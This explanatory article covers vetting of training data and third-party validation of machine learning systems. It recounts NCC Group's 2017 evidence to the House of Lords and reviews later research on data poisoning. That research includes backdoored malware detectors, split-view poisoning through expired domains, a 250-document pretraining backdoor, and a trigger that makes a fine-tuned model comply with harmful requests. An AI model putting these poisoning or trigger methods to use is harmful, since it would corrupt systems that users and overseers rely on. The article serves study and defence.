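# Vetting training data and independent validation as security measures for machine learning

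## What does it mean to vet training data and validate a system independently?

A machine learning system learns its behaviour from examples, called training data, instead of following rules written by a programmer. Vetting this data means checking where a data source comes from, who has handled it and what it contains before deciding whether to use it. Independent validation, also known as third-party validation, means that someone who neither built nor operates the system tests the system or its maker's claims about it. Security practitioners, including the British company NCC Group in its 2017 evidence to the House of Lords, have urged both measures because anyone who can alter the data can alter the system's behaviour.

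### How a malware detector learns

A malware detector makes a useful running example, because its makers can hardly avoid taking data from strangers. Suppose a security company wants a program that looks at a file on a customer's computer and decides, before the file runs, whether it is malicious. The company gathers a great many files, some malware and some ordinary software, and attaches a label to each: 1 for malicious, 0 for benign. A piece of code turns every file into a list of numbers, its features, which might record the file's size or the operating system functions it calls. A training algorithm then searches for a formula F that takes the features and returns the right label as often as possible. Write x₁ for the features of the first file, y₁ for its label, and so on up to N files. The algorithm looks for the F that makes this average as small as it can:

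(1/N) × [loss(F(x₁), y₁) + loss(F(x₂), y₂) + … + loss(F(x_N), y_N)]

The loss is a penalty for a wrong answer. Each file adds its own term to the sum, so anyone who contributes a file slightly influences the resulting formula. That formula is the model, which the company ships to label files that were not in the collection.

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how security vendors typically get their files. Many come from threat-intelligence platforms, where users can submit files. The platform scans each file with a pool of existing anti-virus engines, and their verdicts become the label. A vendor may add a small set of files that its own staff have vetted. Vendors would find it hard to give up the outside files, because a good detector needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files. Harmless software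 is also surprisingly difficult to cover, since it includes programs that a firm wrote for its own use, several versions of popular programs, and software built with different compilers. Screening that many files takes specialist staff and tools. The company in this example also collects files from its customers' machines and retrains the detector on them.

### Accidents, poisoning and altered inputs

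Training data can be flawed without anyone intending it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Marcks von Würtemberg and Lewis, 2017), by two NCC Group employees, retells an old and possibly apocryphal story about US army researchers who wanted software to spot Russian tanks in photographs. The system did very well on the test pictures but failed in the field. All the tank pictures had been taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny ones, so it had learned to recognise clouds. This is an example of bias, a pattern in the sample that does not hold in the world. The paper also cites a case closer to the running example, in which several machine learning engines flagged a harmless "Hello World" program, the traditional first exercise in programming, as malicious. The vendors' explanations mostly involved how they had trained the engines.

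Training data also becomes outdated. A detector trained on last year's malware may miss this year's, a gradual mismatch known as data drift.

In data poisoning, someone deliberately adds, alters or removes training data to change what the system learns. Witnesses in 2017 also used the terms "data sabotage" and "taint". A single mislabelled file looks the same whether a tired analyst or an attacker produced it, but accidents and attacks differ in where they do damage. Accidental errors can occur anywhere in the data, and ordinary testing has a fair chance of finding them, although in the tank story the test pictures shared the flaw and the system passed. An attacker chooses where to do the damage and has every reason to pick a place that ordinary testing misses.

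In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) use the term availability poisoning for attacks that degrade a system's overall performance. For example, someone might submit thousands of harmless programs labelled as malware until the detector raises so many false alarms that customers switch it off. Standard measures of accuracy usually reveal such attacks. Targeted poisoning changes the system's answer for only a few chosen files.

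A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that the system shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, which in a file could be an unusual combination of otherwise valid feature values. Severi and colleagues gave an exact definition. Let F be the detector that the company would have trained on clean data and F_b the one it actually trained. Let X be ordinary files and X_b files that carry the trigger. The ideal backdoor satisfies

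F_b(X) = F(X), while F(X_b) = y and F_b(X_b) ≠ y,

where y is the correct label. On ordinary files the two detectors agree exactly. On malware with the trigger, the clean detector answers "malicious" and the backdoored one answers "benign". If the company holds back a million files for testing and none of them is malware with the trigger, its accuracy figure will be the same to the last decimal.

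The problem is worse if the test files come from the same poisoned feed. In the attack that Severi and colleagues studied, the planted files are genuine harmless programs with the trigger added and the correct label, "benign". A backdoored detector classifies those correctly too. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) describes a narrower variant that aims to protect only the attacker's own malware. The detector may still flag other people's malware, even when it contains the trigger, so a tester who guessed the trigger and added it to existing malware samples could see nothing wrong.

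*AI Data Security* (2025) advises that a slow change in a system's performance is more likely to be drift, while an abrupt change is a reason to suspect an attacker. The US National Security Agency wrote this guidance with other American agencies and partners in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. The rule of thumb seems reasonable for availability poisoning, but it would miss a well-made backdoor, which doesn't change ordinary performance until somebody uses it.

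An evasion attack is a separate problem because it targets a finished system, whose training data may be clean. The attacker might alter a piece of malware until an unmodified detector misclassifies it, or put stickers on a stop sign so that a car's camera misreads it. Even thorough vetting of training data therefore does not protect against evasion. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only class in the literature that requires both an altered input and earlier access to the training data. The vocabulary of 2017 blurred the distinction between tampering with training data and fooling a finished system. Marcks von Würtemberg and Lewis wrote of data taint "during training and/or operation", which covers both.

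### Where the data can change

The data supply chain is everyone and everything that data passes through between its origin and the system that uses it. For the detector, it begins with whoever wrote the file. A poisoner at this point writes or modifies a harmless program so that it carries the trigger, then waits for someone to collect it.

The next stage is collection. The threat-intelligence platforms accept files from anyone, including attackers, so an attacker can get a file into the collected data without breaking into a system. An attacker can also change the proportions of file types in the data by submitting one kind in bulk.

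An attacker can influence labels without running the anti-virus engines that produce them. Severi and colleagues treated the labels as beyond the attacker's control and designed their attack around that limit, but Lan, Demetrio and colleagues have since shown a way round it. Without tampering with the labelling process, they embedded small malicious patterns in legitimate files. Anti-virus engines then flagged the files as malware, and these false verdicts entered the datasets as labels. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, describes a similar real incident on the popular platform VirusTotal. Someone had used a code-mutating tool to produce many variants of one ransomware file, and some variants received the label of that ransomware family although they would not run.

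The threat to data in storage and transit is more like ordinary computer crime. An intruder, or an employee with the right password, can swap files, flip labels or delete examples. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), a study commissioned by the British government, lists insiders and badly protected storage among the weaknesses it identifies across a system's life cycle.

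The company then trains the model, using other people's software libraries and feature-extraction code as well as data, and perhaps a ready-made model that it only adjusts. Any of these can introduce a backdoor that the company would not find by inspecting its own files.

Because malware changes, the company has to keep retraining the detector on new files, which gives attackers new chances to plant data. Attackers can also study the product once it is released. Vassilev and colleagues list three documented cases: the VirusTotal incident, mass mailings meant to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and lasted less than a day. In all three, the attackers acted after the first release and relied on the system continuing to learn. Vassilev and colleagues add that poisoning is hard to carry out in the real world, so three cases don't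 mean it is common. Still, a company that vets its data only before launch would miss attacks like these. The NSA and its partners call for fresh verification whenever new data or user feedback goes into a model.

### Three questions about a file

Checks on data answer different questions, and it is easy to take the answer to one for the answer to another.

A company can judge whether a data source is trustworthy from the data's provenance, the record of where it came from and what people did to it on the way. An integrity check shows whether the data has changed since someone recorded it, usually with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. Changing even one character almost certainly changes the hash. To find out whether the content is harmless, a person or program has to inspect it. The company can then remove or correct any suspect items before training, which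 is called sanitisation.

A file can come from a trustworthy source, remain unchanged since it was recorded, and still be harmful. Suppose a company receives a program from a hospital that has been a customer for ten years. The company computed a hash when the file arrived, and today's hash matches. But the hospital's administrator had downloaded the program from a forum, and its author had built a trigger into it. If anything, the hash makes matters worse, because it now certifies the planted file as authentic.

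A file can fail a check of its origin or integrity and still be harmless. An anonymous upload with no history may be a good copy of a text editor, and a company that refuses all such files will soon be short of examples of harmless software. A hash may fail to match only because a technician converted the archive to another format. The NSA and its partners say that a signed record of a file's history helps to judge whether content is authentic but cannot by itself establish that the content is "true".

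A program that is harmless to run can still be harmful as training data. An analyst who runs the hospital's program in a sealed test machine will find that it does nothing bad, and its benign label is correct. The harm comes from what the detector learns when it trains on this program and a few thousand others like it. Vetting training data therefore requires checking whether a file is safe to learn from, which is much harder than checking whether it is safe to run, and malware analysts' tools are mainly for the second task.

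### Who checks, and what they check

Engineers who certify boilers and medical devices have long classified assessments by who performs them. The IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology, defines a first-party assessment as one performed by the person or organisation that provides the object. Electropedia's *second-party conformity assessment activity* (2013) defines a second party as one with a user interest in the object, such as a purchaser or an organisation that represents purchasers. Electropedia's *third-party conformity assessment activity* (2013) defines a third party as one independent of both the provider and user interests.

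When the security company tests its own detector, it makes a first-party check. A hospital that tries the product before buying it makes a second-party check, as does a hospital association that tries it for its members, even if the association considers itself neutral. A laboratory with no stake on either side is a third party. It is less clear how to classify a laboratory that depends on fees from the companies it tests, and the definitions leave the criteria for independence to other standards. The definitions are based on a 2004 text, which ISO (2020) replaced with an edition that added "independence", "validation" and "verification" as separate terms.

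The labels depend on the object being examined, so one company can have several. The company in our example is the first party for its detector and a second party for the feed of files it buys. If the platform certifies that its feed is clean, that is a first-party statement, even though the company receives it from outside.

All three can check either the data or the finished system, and people use the word "validation" for both. In the NSA guidance, a table of the stages of a system's life lists "internal and external validation" under data collection and "model testing" under building and verifying the model. Machine learning engineers also call the examples they set aside while tuning a model a validation set, a use of the word that has nothing to do with outsiders.

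An auditor can examine the detector's training files, their origins and their labels without running the detector. That may expose a corrupt feed, but it will not show how many false alarms the product raises or whether a borrowed component carries a backdoor. A second auditor can run a hundred thousand files through the detector and measure the false alarms precisely, but without seeing the training data, will not know what caused them. What the second auditor can learn depends on access. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs, while white-box access also allows the auditor to inspect the model's internals. Both audits produce evidence, and the process of gathering and judging evidence that a system is as secure as its makers claim is called assurance.

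Marcks von Würtemberg and Lewis thought the best method available in 2017 was black-box testing, in which an evaluator feeds the product samples, some of them deliberately modified, and counts the errors. They also wanted the evaluator to inspect the original training data and ask how old it was. "Validation" can refer to either examination, so a hospital told only that a detector has "passed validation" cannot tell whether the evaluator tested the product, inspected the data, or did both.

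## What did security practitioners tell the House of Lords in 2017 and 2018?

In June 2017 the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, appointed a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to consider the technology's economic, ethical and social implications. The committee published its report, *AI in the UK*, in April 2018. Fifteen of the report's numbered paragraphs deal with criminal misuse, and in them the committee quoted and summarised written evidence from NCC Group. Some of the quoted phrases closely match lines in the 2017 white paper by Marcks von Würtemberg and Lewis, which gives the reasoning at greater length.

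The argument is roughly that people cannot see inside most machine learning products, attackers have many ways to taint the data those products use, and tainted data, once in, is very hard to trace to its source. It is therefore better to keep bad data out than to look for it later or try to prosecute whoever planted it.

### From black boxes to prevention

Marcks von Würtemberg and Lewis described a typical product as an appliance that a customer puts on a network, where it takes in data and gives out decisions. They said the customer knows little about how it reaches those decisions, both because vendors guard their intellectual property and because the algorithm taught itself, so even specialists have little insight into why it classifies things as it does. A contract or a law could address the secrecy by making the vendor open its files to an inspector, but the inspector would still find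 the formula hard to read.

Another witness, the Reverend Dr Lyndon Drake, independently made the first of these points. He wrote that people cannot interrogate and debug the reasoning behind a mistake in many machine learning systems as they can with conventional software.

The committee's summary says attackers have "a myriad of vectors", or routes, for manipulating data because the products are black boxes. The white paper uses nearly the same phrase but gives a different reason. It says a large organisation that feeds a system data such as its network logs may find it impossible to assure the origin and integrity of all that data, which gives adversaries many openings. The white paper's explanation is more convincing. The malware detector described earlier learns from files that anyone can upload, and making its formula perfectly readable would not stop strangers from uploading them,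 although it would make manipulation more likely to be noticed.

NCC Group added that tools and skills were spreading. The white paper mentions Deep-Pwning, a framework released at the hacker conference DEF CON for testing how well models withstand a motivated adversary. Chris Hankin, a professor of computer science at Imperial College London, made a similar point in oral evidence on 28 November 2017, published in the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*. He told the peers that common programming languages now came with libraries of machine learning functions, so people could use the technique without understanding it deeply.

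10x Future Technology, which also sent written evidence, expected the rising value of training data to lead to new crimes. It called them "data sabotage" and named three methods: destroying data, altering it, and injecting large quantities of misleading data. The last method sounds like an attack on a system's overall performance. A backdoor is subtler, and the passages the committee quoted from the two companies don't describe one.

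NCC Group compared finding the source of tainted training data to finding a needle in a haystack, and said that without the source it might be extraordinarily difficult to prosecute anyone by traditional means. If someone tainted a malware detector's training data, for example, an investigator would have to pick out the planted files among tens of millions, find out who uploaded each one, and prove intent, even though every planted file might be a harmless program with a correct label. The claim is strongest for data that comes from strangers, because an employee who swaps files on a company server is easier to catch if the server keeps logs.

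Hankin was asked whether the law was adequate and was fairly relaxed about it. He said legislation would almost inevitably lag behind technology, and prosecutors would make do with existing laws, as they had with identity theft, where they brought most cases under computer misuse or ordinary fraud law. NCC Group's concern was the difficulty of finding the culprit, which his answer does not address and a new offence would not solve.

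NCC Group concluded that protecting data from interference matters more than detecting dangerous data just before a system classifies it, though it mentioned research on such detection. Marcks von Würtemberg and Lewis explained the method, in which a second algorithm wraps around the classifier and rejects suspicious inputs. The wrapper works with any classifier, but somebody has to define a malicious input, and if an attacker's values lie within the permitted range, sanitising them may be "difficult, if not impossible".

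This concession weakens the wider argument. If a planted file is hard to find after training, it is about as hard to find before. Prevention is easier only where the company knows something at collection that it will not know later, such as who supplied a file and how it arrived. This is therefore a good argument for checking the origin and custody of data, but a much weaker one for expecting a company to be able to clean the content.

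The case for vetting training data was plausible in 2017, but Marcks von Würtemberg and Lewis supported it by analogy. Nearly all the attacks they cited from research were on finished systems. Researchers had added pixels to digital images, printed the altered pictures on paper, put stickers on a stop sign, and sent phones voice commands that people could barely hear. The witnesses' examples of flawed training data, the tank story and the malware engines that flagged "Hello World", were both accidents. The committee likewise moved from altered images to the remark that misleading data can harm AI systems more widely.

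### Two proposals

The first proposal, from NCC Group, was for clear processes by which AI applications "carefully vet and sanitise their respective data supply chains", especially where the data comes from untrusted sources such as the internet and end users. This is best read as a job for the people who build and run the applications, although the wording assigns it to the applications themselves. The proposal also covers the data a system uses in operation as well as the data it learns from, which would be difficult for some products. The operator of a self-driving car can check a set of training photographs but cannot vet every stop sign on the road.

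The second proposal concerns finished systems. NCC Group suggested that mandatory third-party validation be considered, to check periodically whether AI systems are effective, especially cybersecurity systems that protect other systems.

In the committee's account, NCC Group proposed vetting training data and independent validation as two separate measures, and did not ask for outsiders to vet the data. A company could vet its data internally, and a laboratory would not need to see that data to carry out the validation.

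The white paper connects data vetting with independent validation by advising that an evaluator also inspect the original training data. It gives the reason that old data could be an early sign of poor performance, and does not suggest checking for tampering. An evaluator who followed only this advice would check the dates on the detector's files and might pass a batch that an attacker had planted the week before.

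The same worry about ageing helps explain why the checks should be periodic. The white paper compares machine learning products with older intrusion detection systems, which recognised attacks from a list of signatures and grew less useful when nobody updated the list. It calls for more research into whether a model needs updating every week, month or quarter. Periodic tests of effectiveness suit that problem well, but they are poorly suited to detecting a backdoor, which leaves ordinary performance unchanged, so the second proposal offers little protection if the first fails.

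NCC Group singled out security products because spam filters, malware detectors and intrusion detectors already had machine learning at their core, and their vendors made many claims that, according to Marcks von Würtemberg and Lewis, often lacked independent validation. They also worried that people defer to automated decisions. They named airline pilots' overconfidence in automation as a leading cause of modern aviation accidents and asked whether security staff were making the same mistake.

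Hankin's evidence provides a further reason, although he did not draw the conclusion himself. He described products from the British company Darktrace that install a monitor on a customer's network, quickly learn what normal traffic looks like, and then flag anything abnormal. Because the monitor trains on live traffic, it may learn to treat an intruder's traffic as normal if the intruder is already active during training.

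### Ten questions for a buyer

Marcks von Würtemberg and Lewis ended their paper with ten questions for anyone about to install a machine learning system. They offered them as a starting point, mainly for people new to the subject. In shortened form:

1. Which datasets did the system learn from, and are they current and suited to the place where it will run?
2. How often does the system retrain, or how often should it?
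3. What testing has there been of false positives and false negatives (false alarms and misses)?
4. What testing has there been against deliberate attack?
5. What defences does the system have, such as training on hostile examples or detection of drift?
6. How much trust will people place in its decisions?
7. How much human supervision will it need, and can a person override it?
8. Does it raise moral problems?
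9. How transparent is the algorithm, and what auditing exists?
10. What assurances exist in the data supply chain?

Only the tenth question deals directly with the subject of NCC Group's first proposal, and it is one of the vaguest. A vendor selling the detector to a hospital could truthfully reply that it buys its files from a well-known platform. The hospital would learn little from that, since anyone can upload to the platform. It would do better to combine the first and tenth questions by asking for the name of every dataset and who could have contributed to each.

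A good answer to one question can make another harder to answer. A vendor who retrains the detector every week can answer the second question well, because the product keeps up with new malware. But each retraining also brings in new files from outside, so the vendor has more to explain in response to the tenth question.

All ten answers are first-party or second-party statements, because they come from the vendor or the buyer's own staff. An outside laboratory could test the answers to the third and fourth questions by running its own samples through the product and counting the errors. For the tenth, the white paper sets no standard for a satisfactory answer and names nobody to check it. Vendors would need to make such checks possible in advance, and the authors recommended building auditability into algorithms during development so that third parties can monitor and criticise their behaviour.

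The practitioners wrote that assuring the origin and integrity of all the data a system takes in "may be impossible", particularly in large organisations, and that some risk from tainted data will always remain. Vetting is still useful because a company can exclude its worst sources, but vetted data may still contain tainted data.

### How serious were the attacks?

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence wrote that it was not yet clear how serious the problem was in real-world scenarios, because most known attacks were fragile. An altered picture might fool a system from one angle but stop working when somebody rotated it or zoomed in slightly. The committee added that recent experiments had shown that more robust attacks were possible.

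The committee's doubt about evasion was fair, but it does not apply to data sabotage. A poisoned training file corrupts what the system learns, so the attack does not depend on showing a camera an object at the right angle. The committee cited no experiment on corrupted training data in these paragraphs, so its doubt does not show how serious that danger is.

Other evidence on the scale of the threat concerned attackers who use AI, which is a separate matter. The committee cited a poll from the 2017 Black Hat security conference, in which 62% of attendees believed that hackers were already using machine learning. Mark Briers, who directed the defence and security programme at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science, had seen no evidence of AI malware on corporate networks during his years in industry, though he expected that to change within five to ten years.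 His observation deserves more weight than the poll, which measured only what attendees believed.

The most prominent incidents of the previous year were the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks and the breach at the credit agency Equifax. Hankin told the peers that all of them happened because people were running unpatched software, and that they had nothing to do with AI. A firm in 2017 that had not installed its updates should have done so before checking where its training data came from.

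He was more worried about attacks against AI, though, than the committee's report suggests. The committee quoted his remark that AI is "not the only answer" for defending systems but left out the work that led him to it. His team had been training an artificial attacker to evade the team's own state-of-the-art classifiers, and he reported that it could. He said that an attacker who can get into the right part of the system can learn a lot about what the classifier is doing, add enough noise to an attack and evade detection, with very high success rates. The need for access is an important limit on this result, and he gave no figures.

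He proposed relying on several sources of information at once. His example was Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iranian uranium enrichment by making centrifuge rotors spin too fast. Attackers might have evaded an AI detector watching the network, had there been one, but anyone standing near the centrifuges would probably have heard that something was wrong. Unlike NCC Group's proposals, this defence still works when a detector has been fooled and nobody knows why. However, it costs more, and many systems have no independent sign of trouble comparable to the centrifuges' noise.

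### What the committee recommended

The committee noted the witnesses' concerns and said it was surprised that the Cabinet Office's interim cyber security science and technology strategy of December 2017 discussed the opportunities of AI for security but did not mention the risks. It thought the omission especially important because the Government was under pressure to open more of its data to the public. It wrote that measures must protect the integrity and veracity of that data, and that private companies should have advice on protecting theirs.

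The committee's formal recommendation was narrower than NCC Group's proposals. It recommended that the final version of the strategy take account of the risks of AI as well as the opportunities. It also called for further research into protecting public and private datasets against sabotage, with the results turned into guidance. It did not ask for a duty on companies to vet their data.

The report mentions mandatory third-party validation only as a suggestion from NCC Group, and the committee neither endorsed it nor argued against it. One member, the Bishop of Oxford, had asked Hankin and Briers in November whether they saw compulsory stress-testing as part of the future. Neither gave a direct answer. Hankin talked about his classifiers, and Briers predicted a large market for "AI ethical hackers", whom organisations would hire to break into their AI systems and find weaknesses.

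A few paragraphs earlier, the committee did make a demand, saying that research funders "must insist" that applicants explain how others might misuse their work and what they would do to prevent it. For AI products, however, its general view was that AI-specific regulation was not appropriate at that stage, and compulsory testing would have been such regulation. This probably explains the committee's silence on compulsory testing, although it did not give this reason itself.

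The committee called for new approaches to "the auditing of datasets" to stop past prejudice from passing into automated systems, so this recommendation does not directly support NCC Group's case. An auditor with that brief would check, for example, whether the data represents women fairly, and would have no particular reason to look for a few thousand planted files. The committee's press notice, UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018), includes the recommendation but mentions neither data sabotage nor third-party validation. The UK Government's reply of June 2018, *AI in the UK*, welcomed the report in general terms.

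### A witness with something to sell

NCC Group sells security testing, so a law requiring testing would bring customers to firms like it. That interest does not make its argument wrong, but it is a reason to ask how much of the argument depends on taking the company's word. NCC Group continued to give evidence on AI, including to a Lords inquiry into large language models (NCC Group, 2023).

Most of NCC Group's evidence can be checked without relying on the company's word. Drake confirmed that trained models are difficult to read, and the committee mentioned no testing service that he offered. Anyone can verify from how threat-intelligence platforms work that outsiders contribute data to security products. The incidents involving VirusTotal, Gmail's spam filter and Tay show that people sometimes feed bad data to systems that keep learning. The claim about tracing is harder to check, and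 NCC Group hedged it heavily. The company also had little to gain from admitting that complete assurance of data may be impossible, which makes its evidence more credible.

The proposal that operators should vet their data holds up reasonably well by this standard, because operators would do most of the work themselves, although some would no doubt hire consultants. A buyer can also accept the white paper's advice not to take vendors' claims "as gospel" without trusting NCC Group, since the advice applies equally to NCC Group's own claims.

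The witness's interest matters most when judging the word "mandatory". The white paper recommends that buyers question vendors and warns that regulators in some sectors may not accept "it's a black box" as an answer, but it does not call for compulsion. Justifying a legal duty would require showing that buyers would otherwise ask for too little testing. NCC Group's remark that security products safeguard other systems suggests an argument for this, because a detector's failure can harm people who had no say in buying it. That is a decent reason to treat these products differently, but it needs supporting evidence, and the committee's report has none on how often the products fail or whether outside tests would have caught the failures.

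It was also unclear who could do the testing. Briers thought that in 2017 the work would need people "with doctorates and beyond". Hankin, who had helped to certify master's degrees in cybersecurity, said the criteria did not include in-depth knowledge of machine learning, and he saw a danger of the two fields growing apart. If the law had required testing at that point, every vendor of security software would have had to rely on a very small pool of testers.

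## How easily can training data be corrupted in practice?

The Lords committee had no experiments on corrupted training data to cite in 2018, but researchers have since run many. They found that outsiders can get material into the training data of large AI systems, and that a few hundred planted documents can give a model a hidden behaviour. It is much less clear whether the behaviour would last until the public uses the model, or how often anyone tries to corrupt training data outside a laboratory.

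Most of the experiments used language models, the systems behind chatbots. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, mostly from the public web. During post-training, which comes next, its developers train it on smaller, selected sets of examples so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Fine-tuning is the general term for training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

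### Web addresses that change hands

Many large image collections are lists of web addresses and captions, and anyone who wants the pictures has to download them from the original sites. Someone who downloads a picture a year after the list was compiled gets whatever is at the address by then, which may not be the picture the compiler saw.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied what happens when a website's owner lets its domain name lapse. Anybody can then buy the name and put different images at the old addresses, which the researchers called split-view poisoning. They found that many popular datasets had included sites with few or no checks, and that someone could buy domains that had expired months earlier and so control "a modest fraction of the entire dataset". They also looked for signs that someone was already doing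 this and reported that nobody was.

*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a later paper on backdoors, describes such attacks as possible "at low monetary cost". The attacker does not break into any system, and every address on the list remains correct. Publishing a hash of each original picture beside its address would let a downloader detect that the picture had been replaced.

Access to the data is useful to an attacker only if a realistic amount of planted material changes what the model learns.

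### Two hundred and fifty documents

In earlier pretraining experiments, the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. If attacks did require a fixed percentage, attackers would have to corrupt more text with each generation of models, because larger models train on more of it.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption directly in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a given amount of computing. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random positions.

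The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers chose this fairly harmless behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many other backdoors show up reliably only after further training. They measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. They had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. A rise of 50 already meant visibly degraded text. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size finished training with a rise of more than 200.

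The passages without the trigger served as one control. As a second control, the team trained the 600-million-parameter and 2-billion-parameter models on half and on double the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of model size from the effect of the amount of clean data. The backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents each time. The team trained three models for every set-up, each with a different random seed, for a total of 72.

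The results varied somewhat between models, despite the description "near-constant". In Anthropic's chart of the runs with 250 documents, the smallest model learned the backdoor last and ended with a rise of about 240, while the others ended between roughly 400 and 520. With 500 documents, the curves are almost the same. This suggests that 250 is not far above the minimum for this attack, and it gives no sign that larger models are safer.

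Souly and colleagues then tried a different behaviour on Pythia, an openly available model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its pretraining with poisoned examples that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. One poisoned model scored within one percentage point of the clean original on eight standard benchmarks.

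The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The amount of clean data hardly affected the number of poisoned examples required. A formula that they fitted to the results gives the success rate as

0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the number of examples in the dataset and β the number of poisoned ones. By this formula, an attacker who wants 80% success needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The authors warn that other formulas might fit equally well within the range they tested, so these figures are best taken as a picture of how slowly the requirement grows.

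### Why a count matters more than a percentage

The poisoned pretraining documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 13 billion × 20 = 260 billion tokens. Dividing 420,000 by 260 billion gives 0.0000016, or 0.00016%. This is a share of the tokens and not of the documents. The same calculation for all four sizes shows how far the percentage can fall while the attack still works:

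| Parameters | Tokens of training text | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Documents needed to make up 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

If attackers needed 0.1% of the data, poisoning the largest of these models would take about 155,000 documents, and larger models would take more. One person can write 250 documents. As developers collect data from more of the web, attackers get more places to leave poisoned documents, and anyone looking for them has more text to search.

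The result is surprising because training minimises an average over all the examples, so each planted document should count for less as the total grows. One likely reason it doesn't is that clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so they teach the model nothing that contradicts the planted link. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution. They also suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, but they left that for future work.

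Adding clean data can make a poisoning attack more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to recognise handwritten digits. They gave it 500 poisoned pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7", along with correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the program labelled them "7" 9.8% of the time. This rose to 60.5% when they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data.

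With only the poisoned pictures, either the shapes 0 to 4 or the patch could have meant "seven". The clean pictures ruled out the shapes. Clarke and colleagues found similar effects in fine-tuned language models, although there too the attacker needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. The poisoned share was also far larger than in the 250-document experiment, at around 5% in the digit example before counting the other clean digits. The finding therefore does not mean that more web text would strengthen a backdoor made of a few hundred documents, but it does make diluting poisoned data with clean data a poor defence.

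For availability poisoning, which makes a model worse at everything, the percentage remains the right measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched pairs of models, one on clean text and one on text in which they had corrupted a share ε of the tokens. They then compared the two models' perplexity on clean text. The relative increase roughly followed

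Δ ≈ C × ε^a,

where C and a change with the size of the model and the length of training. This kind of damage grows with the corrupted share, so an attacker has to supply more text as the dataset grows.

### Getting the documents in

The attack in the 250-document experiment works only if the documents reach the training set, and the researchers put them there themselves. Anthropic acknowledges that getting material into the training set was already the main obstacle for attackers. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer to add more poisoned text.

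Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker might manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used collection of training text, which is well over a thousand times the share that sufficed for the 13-billion-parameter model. However, this is an upper estimate for one unusually open and widely copied source.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment left on somebody else's web page would end up in training data. To avoid harming anyone, they posted nothing online and worked with copies of pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. They replaced existing comments in the copies with planted text, then ran the copies through published filtering tools.

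They found comments on 3.4% of the pages. The software that extracts plain text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages concerned then passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying the three gives the chance that a planted comment on a randomly chosen page reaches the training data:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into a dataset. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting.

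The estimate probably overstates what an attacker could do. It counts every page with comments as open to anyone, although some sites require an account and some have moderators who delete spam. The planted comments were also short, averaging 37.5 words. Souly and colleagues used documents that averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments may well not have the same effect as their 250 documents.

Text in automatically placed advertisements did not reach the training data, because it does not appear in the page text that crawlers save. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims they had planted. Rewriting all web text would therefore have a good chance of stopping the attack in the 250-document experiment, but would be much less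 likely to stop ordinary-looking propaganda.

An attacker who can change a finished model doesn't need access to its training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that researchers inserted false medical facts into a model by changing 1.1% of its weights (parameters). They confirmed the effect with 1,025 incorrect statements, and the model performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks. This is as serious as poisoned data for a hospital supplier that builds on someone else's model.

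### Attacks outside the laboratory

None of the documented cases described earlier (VirusTotal, Gmail's spam filter and Tay) involved a backdoor planted in a language model's pretraining data.

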